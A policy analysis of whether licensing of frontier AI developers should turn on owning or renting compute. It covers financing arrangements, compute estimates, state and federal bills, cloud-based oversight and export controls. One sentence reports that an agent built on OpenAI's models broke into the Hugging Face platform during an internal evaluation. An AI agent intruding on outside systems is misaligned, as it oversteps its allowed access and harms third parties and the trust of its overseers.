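# Owned versus contracted compute as a licensing criterion for frontier AI developers

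## What it means to own or rent compute, and why a licence might ask

Compute usually means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with the buildings and electricity those chips need. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, need a great deal of it. Some own their chips, directly or through a parent company. Others rent them from cloud companies, several of which build competing models.

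A government that licensed frontier developers would have to decide whether it matters if an applicant owns or rents its compute. It could require ownership, accept a sufficiently firm contract, or make no rule on the matter. No known statute or bill makes owning compute a condition for developing frontier AI, though some laws do refer to the amount of compute used to train a model. Regulators of airlines, electricity grids and banks have had to settle similar questions about aircraft, grid connections and computer systems, and their rules are a useful comparison.

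### Why frontier models take so much computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms specify the operations to perform, data are what those operations work on, and compute carries them out. During training, a neural network processes enormous quantities of text or images and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights. The amount of compute this takes depends on how many weights there are, how much data there is and how often the network goes over the same data. Developers have increased that amount because the general performance of language models improves predictably with more compute. Serving users after training also takes chips, because the developer runs many copies of the model at once.

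Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model in 2024 on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in one of the largest known training runs of its time, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Developers also need chips for the experiments that precede the final training run. Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which only $2.38 billion went to serving customers. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An interruption in supply would therefore disrupt work on new models as well as the operation of existing ones.

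Compute also attracts regulators because chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power and come from very few manufacturers, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Sastry and colleagues conclude that officials can detect compute, count it and restrict access to it far more easily than they can with the other inputs. Their argument concerns chips and how they are used, so it applies whether a developer owns the chips or rents them.

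### Five ways to get hold of chips

Several arrangements fall between owning everything and renting by the hour, and the words "own" and "rent" describe them poorly. They can be distinguished by who has legal title to the chips, who runs them, who can switch them off and who takes the loss if they arrive late. The table shows what is usual for each arrangement, though individual contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Title to the chips | Who operates them | Who can cut off use | Who bears lateness |
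|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips in own building | Developer or its parent | Developer | Developer; a creditor after default | Developer |
| Own chips in a leased building (colocation) | Developer | Developer runs the chips; landlord often runs power and cooling | Developer; landlord if rent stops | Landlord loses rent; developer has idle chips |
| Chips leased through a financing company | Financing company | Developer, often with contractors | Owner or guarantor after default | Lenders and landlord in part; developer goes without |
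| Dedicated capacity at a cloud provider | Cloud provider | Provider runs the hardware; developer runs its software | Provider, within the contract | Provider often goes unpaid; developer goes without |
| On-demand cloud | Cloud provider | Provider runs the hardware; developer runs its software | Provider | Developer, since nobody has promised it anything |

SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI and which now belongs to SpaceX, comes closest to owning both its chips and the buildings that house them. Most of its compute is in two SpaceX sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Such a company needs nobody's permission to keep its machines running, but it also has no compute supplier to blame, or to stop paying, when they aren't ready. The machines may be unusable even after the chips arrive. Epoch AI notes reports that many of Nvidia's GB200 systems stood unused for months in early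 2025, after cloud companies had received them, because the racks overheated.

Even SpaceX leases some of its machines. De la Maza's *Apollo funds back $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute and scale* describes a vehicle of the investment firm Valor that buys $5.4 billion of hardware and leases it to an xAI subsidiary. The lease is "triple-net", which ordinarily means the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. SpaceWar puts the total payments under SpaceX's disclosed Valor lease at about $20.2 billion. These are brief secondary accounts, but they are enough to show that calling SpaceX "the company that owns its compute" can mean only that it owns most of its compute, not all of it.

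Colocation splits the risk of delay between the owner of the building and the owner of the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines five sites under development for Anthropic, including Lake Mariner, where subsidiaries of the data-centre developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion to build and own the facility. Fluidstack, which supplies data-centre capacity to AI companies, leases it for an initial ten years and provides it to Anthropic. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is delivered, so a delay costs TeraWulf, which has also committed to fund completion. Delay worries TeraWulf's lenders too, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains the 7.75% interest they charge. These terms do not compensate a tenant whose chips are ageing in a warehouse, so an AI developer that owns its chips and leases its building still bears the risk of delay on the chips,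 which cost more than the building.

Ownership is most separate from use when a financing company buys the chips, as in Epoch AI's account of the racks going to Anthropic's new sites. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo have committed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company created for the transaction. It uses the money to buy racks of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt, and the racks are the collateral. Broadcom, which sells the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers any remaining shortfall for the lenders it protects, up to a reported $29 billion. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment.

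Anthropic owns neither the racks nor the buildings that house them, but it can use both for as long as it pays. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, the company calls this approach Anthropic Direct. Partners supply the property and power and run the data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. One purpose is to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. The weak point is probably coordination between the contracts, because racks and buildings come from different companies on different schedules, and a rack that arrives before its building is ready can't be used.

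In a contract for dedicated capacity, the cloud company keeps title to the machines and reserves them for one customer for a fixed period. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, agreed to do this for OpenAI in a contract worth up to $11.9 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). The customer can have considerable control over the machines. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is for a "bare metal environment", meaning whole physical servers on which the customer installs its own software. The provider can still switch the machines off, but the contract restrains it from doing so.

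Those contracts differ widely. According to a list Tom's Hardware compiled from Anthropic's share prospectus, the agreements with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay, which means Anthropic owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Nscale, a smaller cloud company, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end $34.9 billion of a $41.3 billion agreement with Lambda, another small provider, if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its own building in time. From early 2027, either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice. A rule that treated all "contracted compute" alike would treat a seven-year commitment the same as a three-month one.

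On-demand cloud is the arrangement furthest from ownership. The customer pays for what it uses, and the provider reserves no capacity for it. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its committed supply, typically at a higher unit price. A frontier developer could not plan a large training run around capacity that might be unavailable the next week, which is presumably why developers sign long contracts.

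### Who uses the compute, and who owns it

Because fleets mix chips of several makes, the research group Epoch AI converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may do different amounts of work.

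Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference (running finished models) at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
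| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Alphabet, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

Some of the figures are more reliable than others. OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI is a competitor and not a disinterested source, and the figure fits poorly with reports that Anthropic spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. For SpaceXAI, the documentation has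 a slightly higher figure, 635,000, than the announcement. The ranking of OpenAI and Google DeepMind is uncertain because their ranges overlap almost entirely.

The finding about ownership is much firmer, because it does not depend on the size of the fleets. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use; Epoch AI attributes "virtually all" of it to their cloud partners. By the median estimates, the two companies are the largest and third-largest users of compute among the five. Both are reportedly interested in acquiring their own compute, but a rule requiring ownership would have excluded them at the end of 2025.

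By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Four of the five rent compute to OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

It would be a mistake to read the size of a laboratory's supply off its parent's fleet. Google's case shows why, and the arithmetic is short. Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and supposes that 69% of them were installed and running. Alphabet's chief financial officer has indicated that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Some of the cloud half still runs DeepMind's models for business customers, so Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of that half and 57% of the rest:

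0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

On this estimate, Alphabet owned about three times as much compute as its laboratory could use. Epoch AI admits that the 35% and the 57% are largely guesswork, and DeepMind's true share of the running fleet might be anything from a third to two thirds. Anthropic, which rents from Google, was using part of the rest. Counting compute by ownership would have credited Google with chips that were training a rival's models.

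Meta's position is similar. It owned about 2.31 million H100-equivalents, and roughly half of its running compute went to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Late in 2025 it also signed large contracts for cloud capacity, including CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, though little of this capacity was probably in use by the end of the year. Google also rents compute, although Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls it the most compute-rich firm in the world. Under an agreement of June 2026, it rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Google secured a right to terminate the agreement if SpaceX missed the delivery date.

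### Title and control

A regulator writing a licence condition on compute could test whether the applicant legally owns the compute (a title test) or has secure and exclusive use of it, whoever owns it (a control test).

Anthropic fails a title test for the TPUs it leases but would probably pass a control test, at least until a default, when control could move to Broadcom. Google gets the opposite result for the chips it leases to Anthropic, because it holds title but cannot use them itself during the contract. A developer that rents capacity on demand fails both tests.

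Legal title is the easier thing to check in simple cases, but large data centres are seldom simple. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* on chip ownership that it assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, because joint ventures and special-purpose companies hold part of the compute commonly attributed to technology companies, and because a company may have pledged the chips it does own as collateral. A regulator could not use such figures for a licensing decision. It would have to read the leases and loan agreements, and decide whether a parent company's title counts as the laboratory's and whether a developer that owns half its chips is an owner.

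A deeper problem with a title test is that an applicant can pass it by redrafting its financing, so the test is unlikely to change much in practice. Suppose Anthropic bought the racks itself, with money from the same investors and the same guarantee from Broadcom. It would then pass, but the lenders would still have a claim on the racks, the same landlord would still control physical access to them, and Broadcom would still step in after a default.

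A control test is difficult to write because "secure" and "exclusive" need numerical thresholds, such as a minimum contract length and a minimum notice period for the supplier. Exclusivity also raises a problem that Epoch AI encountered when counting compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds for their own customers, and the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. A careful control test would exclude these chips because the developer doesn't control them, even though they run its model.

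A laboratory inside a large company is the most awkward case. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, owns all the compute DeepMind uses, so DeepMind would pass either test on an ordinary reading. But Alphabet can move capacity from DeepMind to paying cloud customers by an internal decision, while Google cannot so easily end its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore be more certain than DeepMind of having its chips next year, even though it rents them.

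### What kind of licence, and for what purpose

How much ownership of compute matters depends on what the licence is for. A safety licence determines who may develop or release a model. That decision should depend on whether the applicant can do so without causing serious harm, so owning chips is relevant only if it makes harm less likely. A licence may instead determine who is eligible for something scarce, such as an allotment of chips, a public site with a power connection, or a subsidy. In that case the authority has more applicants than it can satisfy, and it has reason to care whether the winner will use what it gets.

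Sastry and colleagues make a related distinction between enforcement, in which governments use compute to uphold prohibitions on reckless or malicious development, and allocation, in which they use it to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. An ownership condition could make sense for one purpose and not the other. For example, governments have subsidised access to compute for people outside the big technology companies. If such a subsidy required applicants to own compute already, it would exclude nearly everyone it was meant for.

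The most obvious benefit a legislator might hope for from requiring ownership is continuity of supply. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic has told investors that its business could suffer if outside compute is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all at once its suppliers, investors and competitors. These disclosures establish the concern, but they don't show whether developers that own their compute have fewer interruptions.

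Ownership might also show that an applicant is serious, since someone who has bought the chips has money at stake. So does someone with a contract that cannot be cancelled, and about 80% of the $518 billion in that prospectus was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Another possible aim is security, since a developer that runs its own machines in its own building has to let fewer outsiders into the place where its models are stored. A legislator might want a single accountable party, instead of a developer, a cloud company, a landlord and a lender who can each blame the others. A government might also want national control, believing that it can more easily inspect or restrain chips whose owner is within its jurisdiction.

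Any of these claims about what ownership does could be wrong, and each needs its own test. Airline schedules and late data centres bear on continuity, and the rules for joining the queue to connect to the electricity grid bear on seriousness. Bank supervision bears on accountability and, to some degree, security, while American export controls bear on national control.

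## Frontier AI laws and licensing proposals: how they count compute

The frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union apply to developers based on the models they train, and count rented and owned chips the same way. Most bills before Congress do the same. Two measures treat ownership differently. A 2023 order, since revoked, required those who possessed a large computing cluster to report it, and an October 2026 proposal would forbid AI companies from owning their infrastructure.

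| Measure | Status, December 2026 | What brings a developer under it | Rented and owned compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Count alike |
| EU AI Act | Enacted | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations | Count alike |
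| FRONTIER Act | In committee | More than 10²⁶ operations; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Count alike, except that purchases may count sooner |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Training worth over $100 million at US cloud prices, plus $500 million in revenue from the system | Count alike; owned chips are priced as if rented |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; separately, holding a very large cluster | Alike for models; the cluster report falls on whoever holds the machines |
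| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not yet a bill | Being an "AI company", which it leaves undefined | Owning infrastructure would disqualify |

### Counting operations

California's SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The Illinois law and New York's amended RAISE Act use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's duties began in January 2026 and New York's begin in January 2027. Most of the Illinois duties, including the first compulsory annual audits by outsiders, begin in January 2028.

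The number of operations depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they work and for how long. Take the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption for a large training run:

16,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 180 days

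A developer that rented those chips for half a year would cross the threshold on the same day as one that had bought them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

When a developer trains a model on a cloud company's machines, it may be unclear which company has "trained" the model. The word "initiated" suggests that it is the customer, since the customer starts the run. On that reading, Anthropic is a frontier developer when it trains on Amazon's chips, and Amazon becomes one only by training a large enough model of its own. Illinois will require covered developers to disclose their corporate ownership every year, according to the National Law Review (2026), but the Review's list of the law's duties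 doesn't mention who owns the chips.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The model's provider must notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties. The Act adds up the computation used in training regardless of who owned the machines.

All these thresholds determine who has duties, not who may build a model. A legislator who wants every dangerous model covered has good reason to ignore whether compute is owned or contracted, because any distinction would give developers a way to avoid those duties. That reasoning does not apply to allocating scarce chips or power.

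### Counting money

Congress's leading proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It starts from the same 10²⁶ operations, then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the past 36 months, counting its affiliates. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill would license the outside organisations that assess very large developers' safety, but not the developers themselves. The Commerce Secretary could still suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

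Spending counts regardless of whether a company has "expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized" it. Cloud fees are ordinarily an expense in the year the service is used, whereas a purchased chip becomes an asset whose cost is spread over several years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the bill's drafters deliberately ignored accounting treatment. Otherwise, a developer that bought its chips could have seemed to spend less than one that rented the same number.

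The timing of payments still makes a small difference. A developer that buys $1.1 billion of chips for training and pays at once enters the large tier that month if its revenue is high enough. One that rents at $400 million a year takes two and a half years to reach $1 billion. This hardly matters for the leading companies, which spend many times more, but a new entrant could face the heavier duties sooner if it buys. The definition also covers development but not serving customers, so both owners and renters would have to divide their compute costs between the two.

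The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the same problem by pricing computing time. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or stopped. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a system is covered if training it cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill therefore values owned chips at what renting them would have cost. Without that rule, a developer whose own machines cost half the cloud price could use twice as much compute to train a model before the law applied. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also valued compute at cloud prices.

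### Counting machines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 has come closer than any other American measure to regulating the possession of compute itself. Under the order, companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report to the Commerce Department on their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who came to "acquire, develop, or possess" a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power to the department.

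The order set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in one data centre with fast connections between them. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold is equivalent to about 50,000 of these chips. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress used the same 10²⁰ figure to define a "covered data center".

A developer that owned such a cluster and trained a frontier model on it would have filed both reports. If it had rented the cluster, it would have reported the model and the cloud company would have reported the machines, so the government would have learned much the same. "Possess" is also broader than "own". It would probably cover a developer that leases racks from a financing company and runs them itself. The order's drafters wanted to know where large clusters were and who held them. Owning a cluster meant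 a developer had to file an extra report, and it brought no advantage. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Bills that come closer to a licence

In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which has the main feature of a licence because developers would have to submit a model to the government before releasing it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to examine the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. The NSA would examine the model's ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and none of these requirements depends on who owns the chips used to train it.

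Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would likewise require approval before an advanced model's release, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer does not describe either proposal as depending on who owns the chips, but the SAFE AI Act might work differently for a developer that rents its chips. Evaluators could see the developer's software and talk to its staff, but would need separate authority to enter the cloud company's buildings.

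Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that it applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, which resembles the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Because this threshold is based on harm, it gives no reason to treat developers that own their compute differently from those that rent it.

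Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the one proposal that makes ownership decisive, and it treats ownership as a disqualification. The Act would require every AI company to hold a public charter, modeled on those of national banks, and have it reapproved every ten years. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jayapal, when asked, said Amazon would have to choose between its cloud and its AI systems.

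On a plain reading, Google, Meta and SpaceX would all have to give up either their data centres or their models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they would already comply, although a ban on cross-shareholdings would affect Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. These results are provisional because the framework doesn't explain how it would apply to particular corporate structures. Even so, no developer could satisfy both this framework and a rule requiring it to own its compute.

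### The events of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. In it, he asked agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order set no compute threshold and, as Crowell & Moring notes, left the NSA director to decide which models it covered. It also stated that it authorised no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

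Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them for about two and a half weeks. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute.

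OpenAI's own statement establishes that the government asked for a limited release. The claim that OpenAI agreed because of what had just happened to Anthropic is weaker, because an organisation that opposes the administration inferred it from the order of events. Whatever the arrangement is called, the government halted two models in June without any law that mentions compute. The controls applied to the models, so Anthropic would have been no safer from them if it had owned every chip it used.

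### Licensing in the research literature

Support for licensing was stronger three years earlier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI then openly advocated licences for powerful models, and describes a later shift towards published safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, dates from that earlier period. It proposed safety standards for risk assessment, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release, along with a duty to register and report. Its options for enforcing the standards and the duty included requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly one to develop it.

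Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a more specific proposal, modeled on the regulation of medicines and aircraft, where a firm can't sell a product until a regulator has approved it based on tests. The largest AI projects would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment. Compute matters to the first approval because the regulator has to know that a training run is about to start, and the compute supplier may be the first outside the developer to know.

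A 2025 proposal would encourage developers to join a regulatory scheme by making their access to chips depend on it. Chip sellers would have to check that buyers had joined, and cloud companies could check developers that rent. All three schemes use compute to find developers or put pressure on them, and none treats owning it as a qualification for a licence.

### Why renting might make a developer easier to oversee

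In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud companies could help enforce AI rules. They note that regulators rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, and that developers may have reasons to obscure this information. A cloud company that hosts a frontier training run already knows who is paying for it. The company also has basic technical data on how its hardware is used, which would probably let it distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate how much compute the run used.

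With that information, a provider could check a customer's reports to the government. If the records showed a training run above the threshold that the customer had not reported, the regulator would know to investigate that customer. The provider could also refuse or cut off service to a developer without a licence. The paper calls these roles record keeper, verifier and enforcer, and adds a fourth, securer, because the provider also protects the machines. It compares them to the duties of banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and stop illicit payments.

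Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when the order was revoked. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring operators of large clusters to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. Heim and colleagues wanted record keeping to extend to domestic customers at the frontier, whose records would matter for a licence in the developer's own country.

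If the argument is right, it counts against requiring developers to own their compute, because only a developer that rents has a second company holding records of what it does. But this advantage of renting is smaller than it first appears.

Cloud companies that also invest in their customers and compete with them have mixed motives. They lose money as suppliers or investors if they report a large customer or cut it off, but as competitors they could gain from learning when a rival's next training run begins, or from interrupting it. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover only a few very large customers. But those are the customers whose suppliers compete with them, so covering only a few does little to reduce the risk. A safer scheme would specify in advance what the provider records, send the records only to the regulator, and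 let the provider cut off service only on the regulator's order. That order would also have to override contracts like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, which limit when the provider may suspend service.

Confidentiality limits how much a provider can check. Without reading a customer's code or data, a provider can probably work out a workload's type and size, but it can't currently check which data went into training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Those details are closer to what a safety regulator wants to know. In July 2026, OpenAI, which rents nearly all its machines, disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Records of how much computing OpenAI was using, and whether it was for training, would probably not have revealed what the agent was doing.

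Developers also spread their work among suppliers. Anthropic rents compute from Google, Amazon and SpaceX, among others, and each has records of only the work it hosts. To find the total compute for one model, a regulator would have to add up the amounts from each provider, so every provider would have to report in the same form.

Heim and colleagues include compute that a company supplies to itself, so that developers that own their machines cannot avoid the duties by calling their use internal. But Google's cloud division would then be reporting on Google's own laboratory, and a regulator could trust its records less than an independent supplier's. The regulator would need inspectors or outside auditors to get the same assurance about DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI.

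Renting compute also does not guarantee that an independent company monitors the developer. The financing company that leases racks to Anthropic holds title to them but is not a cloud provider, and may know little about how they are used. The firms that run the data centres might be able to keep useful records, but someone would have to require them to. Oversight depends on whether an independent company operates the machines, and legal title is a poor guide to that.

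### Who secures the weights

A model's weights are the most valuable thing a thief could take from a developer, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The American laws and bills make the developer responsible for securing the weights wherever they are stored. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires a large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it secures nonpublic weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The EU AI Act also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model's "physical infrastructure". A developer that rents compute can meet that duty only by choosing a secure supplier and writing the requirements into the contract.

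Security work is divided differently in each arrangement. SpaceXAI can control the guards, hardware and software in buildings its parent owns. In a leased building, the landlord may control the doors and power. A cloud provider secures the building and hardware, while the customer controls its own software and the accounts that can reach the weights. Ownership lets fewer outsiders near the weights, but a large cloud company protects many customers and has more experience running secure data centres than a developer building its first. Heim and colleagues see cloud providers as a way to apply common security standards, which is easier with a few large suppliers than with many developers.

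A developer that owns its training chips may still have copies of the weights on machines it doesn't own if it sells its model through other companies' clouds. A security condition would do better to require protection of every copy than to depend on who owns the training chips.

### Public programmes that hand out compute

Government programmes that choose which domestic AI developers to support are the closest existing thing to an eligibility rule for frontier development. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build "sovereign" foundation models, judging them on their technical ability and plans. It offered them chips, data and help with hiring. Upstage, a start-up, won a place alongside Naver Cloud and SK Telecom, which have their own large data centres. The ministry rented chips from those two companies for teams that needed them.

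The IndiaAI Mission also separates building models from owning hardware. Private companies bid to supply chips, and the government subsidises their use by start-ups and researchers. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave the company access to 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Any requirement to have hardware applies to the companies that supply it.

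More is required of applicants for the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large public-private computing centres. The applicants are consortia that offer to finance, build and run the machines. A winning consortium undertakes to deliver the hardware, so it need not have it beforehand, and developers who later use the centre need not own any of it. None of the three programmes appears to require entrants to own compute already, and in South Korea and India such a requirement would have excluded some of the developers the governments chose.

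## US export controls: from chips bought to computing rented

American export controls are the closest thing to a working eligibility rule for compute, because they already determine which foreign companies may have large amounts of advanced compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips, and its decisions depend largely on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. For about four years, however, the controls in practice covered only who received the chips, so a company that could not buy them could still rent access to them and train models.

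### Renting what a company could not buy

The first controls, in October 2022, limited chip shipments to China. Chinese companies responded by buying through foreign subsidiaries, and in 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to chips sent anywhere in the world for a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

That still left a gap, because a company can rent out a chip without moving it. Suppose a Malaysian company buys Nvidia chips, installs them in its own data centre and rents them to a developer in Beijing. The developer sends over its code and data and gets back a trained model, and no hardware leaves Malaysia. BIS had advised that such a service fell outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software,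 or technology to the user".

Chip sales to China's neighbours rose as sales to China fell. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, well above what the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, so the import figures don't measure how much computing Chinese companies rented.

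### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to close the gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to any country. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes how the administration's AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies kept almost unrestricted access, while Macau and the embargoed countries remained shut out. Every other country, including Israel, Singapore and some members of the EU and NATO, could expect approval only up to a quota.

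The quota was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A country's three-year allocation was about three times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

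Companies that wanted more could apply to become "validated end users". A company from the United States or an allied country could get a universal authorisation, which let it build data centres in middle-tier countries without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 outside the top tier, with at most 70,000 in any one country.

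Companies from middle-tier countries could apply for a national authorisation, which covered one country at a time and had quarterly caps. BIS set the caps so that the resulting clusters would be about a year behind those needed to train the most advanced models. Applicants had to meet conditions on the data centre's ownership, physical security, staff, supply chain and permitted uses, and to accept audits and reporting. Some of the Framework's exemptions were also conditional on not renting AI computing to users from embargoed countries.

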